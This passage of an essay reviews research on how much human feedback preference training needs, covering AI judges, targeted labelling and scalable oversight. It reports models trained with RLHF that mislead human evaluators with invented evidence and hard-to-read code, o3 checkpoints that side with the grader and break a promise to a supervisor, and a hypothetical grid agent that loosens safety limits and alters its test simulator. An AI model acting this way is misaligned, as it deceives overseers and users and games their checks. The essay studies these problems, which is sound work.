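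In principle, the same correction can be applied to a reward model's training loss. The corrected loss is the average loss on the AI labels plus the average of the human-label loss minus the AI-label loss on the pairs that have both. Chen, Guo and Li extend their formulas to logistic regression, and a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula is a form of logistic regression. But their results are for simple statistical models, and a correction estimated from a few hundred pairs could be very noisy for a network with billions of parameters.

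The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to training either. A reward model can generalize from one corrected label to many similar pairs, and a developer can collect human labels for the pairs the judge is most likely to get wrong. Both can reduce the number of human labels needed by far more than half, at least on a fixed dataset.

### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), first had GPT-4o label every pair in two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and a set of summaries. They trained a reward model on those labels and ranked the pairs by how much higher it scored GPT-4o's choice than the other answer. GPT-4o was usually right when its choice scored much higher and often wrong when the other answer did better. They automatically reversed the labels that the reward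 model's scores contradicted most strongly and used human labels for the next most doubtful pairs. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and the AI labels that looked reliable, and ranked the pairs again.

For the first dataset, people supplied 6% of the labels, and the reward model's accuracy on new pairs was 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's own labels. For the second, people supplied 7%, and accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 78.8%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large on the first dataset, and 5.3 times as large on the second, as when people labelled randomly chosen pairs. The team then used the reward models to relabel both datasets in full, trained policies on the relabelled data with DPO, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the policies' answers with the starting model's.

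| Source of the labels | Win rate, assistant | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the lead over purely human labels to their filtering, which removes noisy labels. But the lead is only about two points, and no people judged the policies. The accuracy figures also look high, given that Anthropic's own reward model matched its crowdworkers on 67% to 74% of helpfulness pairs. The human labels in this experiment may therefore have been cleaner than a developer would normally get.

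How the human labels were used mattered as much as having them. Accuracy stayed at about 75% when the procedure was repeated without human labels, and rose only to about 76% when human labels were used without the repetition and filtering. Collecting the labels in several batches beat collecting them all at once by up to 4.2%, but very small batches brought no clear further benefit. The team recommends about two batches, which suits developers who buy labels from a vendor in large deliveries.

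When building the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, Liu and colleagues instead used human labels to find the current model's weaknesses and to guide the AI labelling that produced most of the training data. Their annotators could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. In each of eight rounds, the team tested the current reward model on the human-labelled pairs. For every pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar ones from a pool of public data. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

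These rounds produced about a million pairs. The reward models and language models then filtered and relabelled the remaining public data without human help, which brought the total to 26 million. At the pace the annotators worked, people would have supplied roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in nine months, or less than 0.5% of the total. The 8-billion-parameter reward model beat every earlier open reward model on all seven tests.

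Both projects show that AI can do most of the labelling of a fixed set of answers, but neither shows that so few human labels are enough during a long optimization run, which is a harder problem. All the pairs existed before training began, so people never judged answers from a policy that was exploiting the reward model. In RLTHF, DPO also learned only from those fixed pairs.

Routing can miss a judge's errors once a policy starts to exploit them. If the judge always prefers longer answers, a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference. The two will then agree with high confidence on pairs where the longer answer is padded, and RLTHF would treat those labels as reliable. Xu and colleagues partly guard against this by having people check a small sample of the pairs that look easiest, less than 0.1% of the data, before continuing. This check would catch a judge that misapplied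 the task instructions, but it would probably miss a fault that appears in one answer out of fifty.

A developer needs some randomly chosen human labels as well as targeted ones. The random labels measure how far the AI judge is off, including where nobody suspects a problem, and the targeted ones improve the reward model. Targeted labels can't go straight into the average correction, because they come from the pairs where the judge does worst. The developer can adjust for this by dividing each difference between the human and AI labels by that pair's probability of selection, but only if the probabilities are known and every pair had some chance of being selected.

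### Why the human sample is a recurring cost

A correction measured on one policy may be wrong for the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the assumptions behind a correction may not hold equally well for every model in a comparison. This is a problem for successive versions of a policy, since training pushes each one towards answers that the judge overrates. If the judge overrated the policy by 6 points in the first round and overrates it by 20 in the third, reusing the first-round correction makes the third-round policy look 14 points better than it is.

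The correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores also tends to fall, even if the policy finds no new way to exploit the judge's errors. Optimization removes the answers that both score low, so the remaining answers differ less in quality. If the judge's score is quality plus an independent error, and people's scores measure quality exactly, r² is the share of the variance in the judge's scores that comes from quality. When quality varies three times as much as the error, r² is 0.75 and each human label counts for as much as four would without the AI labels. If training cuts the variance of quality by two thirds and the error stays the same, r² falls to 0.5 and each human label counts for only two.

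In Ye and Benton's experiment, the correlation between the proxy and the expert fell during training, and it fell faster for proxies that were easier to exploit. After 350 steps, they updated the proxy's prompt with fresh critiques, but the correlation generally stayed below its starting level. Their expert was an AI model, so the experiment shows the direction of the change but not how large it would be with human experts.

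Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured a similar loss between generations of models. They trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, using solutions from older, weaker models. On solutions from newer, stronger models, the judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate. Training on the newer solutions instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. None of the models had been trained against these judges, and the drop would probably be larger for a model that had. The correct verdicts came from answer keys, but for questions of taste a developer would have to pay people for them.

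The table shows how this could affect a labeling budget. After each of four rounds, the developer wants to know what share of answers people would accept, to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. With human labels alone, the developer would need about 1,070 per round if the share is near 50%. The example uses invented correlations and assumes an unlimited supply of AI labels.

| Round | Correlation r | Human labels needed |
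|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 380 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 540 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 680 |

The total is about 1,800 labels, compared with nearly 4,300 without the judge. At $86 each, they would cost about $156,000 instead of $367,000. The overall saving is 58%, well below the 81% saving in the first round. A developer who kept buying 200 labels per round would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points by the fourth round, too wide to detect a modest decline.

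The developer doesn't need a separate study of r each time, because the labels for the correction also give an estimate of it. That estimate can be rough, since at r = 0.7, setting the weight λ 20% too high or too low increases the variance by only about 4%. With few human labels, though, the standard significance test can give too many false positives, as Gao, Sicilia and Shi found in simulations. If r turns out lower than planned, the developer has to buy more human labels in that round, because extra AI labels can't make up the difference.

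## What changes when models become more capable

A few hundred human labels can correct an AI judge only if those labels are accurate, which becomes harder to ensure as models improve.

More capable reward models require less human feedback. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of labels fixed, larger reward models were overoptimized less. Wolf and colleagues found that combining reward models from successive rounds worked only with their larger ones. Gao and colleagues also found no sign that larger policies exploit a reward model sooner, but they scored all of those answers with a gold model standing in for human judges, and a hard answer takes no more work for that model to score than an easy one. People can need more than an hour to compare two pieces of professional work, and they can miss mistakes in a well-written answer.

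### Preference training can make people worse judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after preference training. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests.

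Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately against two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of arguments on this task and the other to Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Wrong answers that people approved | Verdicts that were wrong |
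|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the model was trained, while the share that were correct barely changed. Evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after its training, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

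The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote programs that were hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58%, but its error was easy to find.

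When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often. The harm seems to come from rewarding what looks right to people, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The programming result is the weaker of the two because the training reward was a deliberately simple check instead of a reward model. Still, the check correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63). Both models are small by today's standards, and nobody has repeated the experiment on models as large as current ones.

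### Why more labels of the same kind don't help

Extra labels cancel out random mistakes only if people are right more often than wrong. Suppose each evaluator independently approves a wrong answer with the probability in the first row of the table. Before training, when that probability was 41%, a majority of 25 evaluators would approve about 18% of wrong answers. After training, when it was 65%, a majority would approve about 94%. The real change would be less extreme, because some questions are harder than others. A reward model fitted to thousands of these labels would consistently give misleading arguments high scores.

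In the same row, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of all answers, more than the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two options.

Giving people more time would probably help, since groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for the questions. But collecting careful labels once may not be enough. People with no time limit also supplied the labels for the task-specific reward model, and the policy trained against it still became more misleading. To correct the problem, a developer would need careful labels on the trained policy's own answers, which Wen and colleagues didn't test.

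### When the space of outcomes is very large

Marklund and colleagues consider a worse case, in which no practical number of labels collected in advance is enough. In their setup, each policy leads to an outcome, which for a coding agent is the whole future record of requests, data and test logs. Each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent information about these rewards, such as preference labels, and the agent uses it to build a proxy reward. The agent also has an exact model of its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

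They compare the agent with two baselines. An untrained policy typically does little, good or bad. A capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward does much worse, because it rearranges the world for a purpose nobody wanted. Its expected true reward is close to zero. A result counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold T between the two baselines. To stay above T, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

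(1/q) × [T log₂(T/z) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − z))]

Here z is the expected true reward from maximizing the best arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has an average chance, across the possible environments, of being brought about by a capable agent, and q is the largest of these averages.

With invented values of T = 0.5 and z = 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If q is one in a million, the designer needs at least 4 million bits. Each label provides at most one bit, so that takes at least 4 million labels, nearly three times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. If q is one in a billion, it takes at least 4 billion labels. The requirement grows with 1/q because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to be accurate for a great many of them. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far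 higher. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of such outcomes.

Their example is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designer can patch each loophole after finding it, but there are too many to rule out in advance.

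The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's reward doesn't help predict another's. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and q becomes the chance that a group is reachable. They argue that q would stay tiny because the outcomes in a group tend to be reachable or unreachable together, but this is doubtful for broad groups. Some future in which the grid runs safely is nearly always reachable, even though any particular future is unlikely to be. If people's preferences mostly depend on broad categories like this, q is close to 1 and the minimum falls to a few bits. The amount of feedback required therefore depends on how finely people's preferences distinguish between outcomes, which nobody has measured.

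The theorem also covers only objectives fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They do not establish when this would prevent a catastrophe. Their result is a reason not to rely on feedback collected in advance for very capable agents, but it includes no estimate of how many labels continuous collection would need. Feedback would also have to arrive before the agent did something irreversible.

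### Scores late in training

Labels can also mislead if a model behaves well only when it expects to be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models follow the grader (whatever process scores their answers) over the people they are supposed to serve.

Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. If each copy writes in the style that its documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the users. The researchers also ran the test with OpenAI's leadership in place of the users and, as a control, with a fictional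 EU law.

They applied this test to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed little between checkpoints, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to invented documents.

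The same test worked with honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

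The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would earn reward. A developer who saw only this result would conclude that training had improved the model. A good score late in training is therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere than the same score early in training.

This affects which answers people should label. Labelling more answers to prompts that the model recognizes as tests only gives a more precise measure of its behaviour on tests. Labels on ordinary use, or on tasks with no sign of a grader, would be more informative, though Højmark and colleagues did not try this. They also studied only one training run, mostly with short coding tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks. The run was meant to improve o3's capabilities, so we can only infer that long preference training would have the same effect.

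The problem extends beyond o3. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

### Helping people judge

If people can't judge a strong model's answers unaided, other models might help them. An AI critic points out possible mistakes in an answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides between them, on the theory that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed testing such aids on tasks where specialists succeed but unaided people and current models fail, so that specialists can check the results. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of these aids don't test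 them on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) selected questions on which GPT-5 mini was least confident and showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. With this help, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came on questions the model had answered correctly. When the model was wrong, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

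They also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people to answer the parts the model was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 points on fact-checking, but did not help with spotting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the parts covered the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) adapted both methods for a much larger test, with 416 raters and 3,957 items on subjects such as deception, bias and unsafe actions by agents. Accuracy, based on the most common answer of three raters, was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with a list of candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, and 64.5% with questions that Gemini had split into parts.

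These averages include large drops in accuracy where the AI was wrong. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with its list. On items that Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with its help. Raters often missed the right answer even when it was on Sonnet's list. Gemini had usually filled in the parts already, so people mostly reviewed its work. Spending much more time did not consistently make people more accurate. The study did not establish that the help caused the differences between conditions, but people in Xu and colleagues' study also benefited mainly where the AI was right.

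When a developer uses human labels to correct an AI judge, giving people help from that same AI can be worse than giving them none. The correction depends on people noticing what the judge missed. With the AI's help, they will repeat more of its mistakes, so the gap between human and AI scores will shrink and the judge will look more accurate than it is. At Shi and colleagues' rates, unaided people would correct 37 of 100 mistakes made by Sonnet, while people who had seen its list would correct 21. Using a different AI to help might not solve this, because accurate models increasingly make the same mistakes.

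AI help that leaves the decision to people looks more promising. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of people reporting illegal content, found that when the AI was wrong, people lost less accuracy with "evaluative" help than with conventional explanations of the AI's recommendation. People decided faster with conventional explanations when the AI was right. Developers may therefore have to give up some speed to keep human judgement independent.

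Unaided people can still add something, since they were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all the items in Shi and colleagues' data. Always choosing whichever answer was right would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for Sonnet alone to 78.0%. But none of the methods Shi and colleagues tested for deciding when to trust people consistently captured much of this gain.

### Whether human supervision will limit progress

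Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the main difficulty is cost. People could eventually assess most of what a model does if they investigated for long enough, but a developer can spend only so much on each of many actions. On this view, AI help is valuable because it improves oversight for the same amount of human time. Wen and colleagues' results on questions fit this view, since people given three minutes failed to match an answer key that people with no time limit had produced.

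Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, developers may do best to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each. The law that Aouad and colleagues propose makes the resulting loss of improvement look tolerable. A budget of $10 million buys about 7.7 million labels at $1.30 each, or 10,000 at $1,000 each. In their model, if one answer in a hundred is relevant to each prompt, buying the smaller number lowers the ceiling on improvement from 4.9 to 3.3 standard deviations. Losing a third of the ceiling would be worthwhile if the cheaper labels were systematically wrong. But 10,000 labels would cover far fewer prompts, and these ceilings are theoretical maximums that real training would not reach.

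Some actions may be too subtle to assess at any affordable price. Shlegeris accepts this objection, but expects the first dangerous models to be only a little smarter than people, so that an AI project could assess any one of their actions by spending its whole budget on it. A reply to the post raises the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a false conclusion rests on so many steps that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find the flaw. Debate could then fail to help the judge even though each step is easy to check.

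*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* is more pessimistic about the quantity of human feedback too, saying that all the human labour available will not be enough for robust alignment. It also sees a chicken-and-egg problem in AI-assisted oversight because, as I understand the objection, developers need trustworthy AI helpers to check whether their AI is trustworthy.

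People also disagree about whether a shortage of human data will slow AI progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and continually accelerate progress. Today, developers improve their data by paying experts to show what they know. Once models surpass the best experts, developers can no longer improve the data this way, and models have to produce better data than any that exists, for instance by thinking for longer or by building tasks that a program can check.

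Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, because each step is lengthened by about the same percentage. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, adding 50% to each makes them take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each is still faster than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

The argument depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If each advance needed proportionally more new data than the last, the acceleration could stop. Forethought also acknowledges that models often learn less from synthetic data than from human data, that firms may refuse to share their records, and that a lack of data could significantly delay AI in matching human researchers. But data in many fields is already close to the level of the best experts. If progress in those fields has not slowed, which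 Forethought considers plausible, the effect may be small.

Even if Forethought is right, human supervision could still be a bottleneck for alignment. Its argument is mainly about data that teaches skills, and models can learn many skills from tasks with checkable answers. But they can't learn from such tasks what people want from them, or whether people would approve of an answer if they fully understood it. Capabilities could therefore grow faster than the supply of reliable labels.

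Faster progress would also leave less time to collect human labels. Shlegeris distinguishes the number of labels a developer can afford from the delay before they arrive, and notes that online training works worse when the delay is longer. More money can buy more labels, but an expert still needs time to read. If a developer moved from a new version every month to one every week, labels that took two weeks to arrive would always be about a model that had already been replaced.
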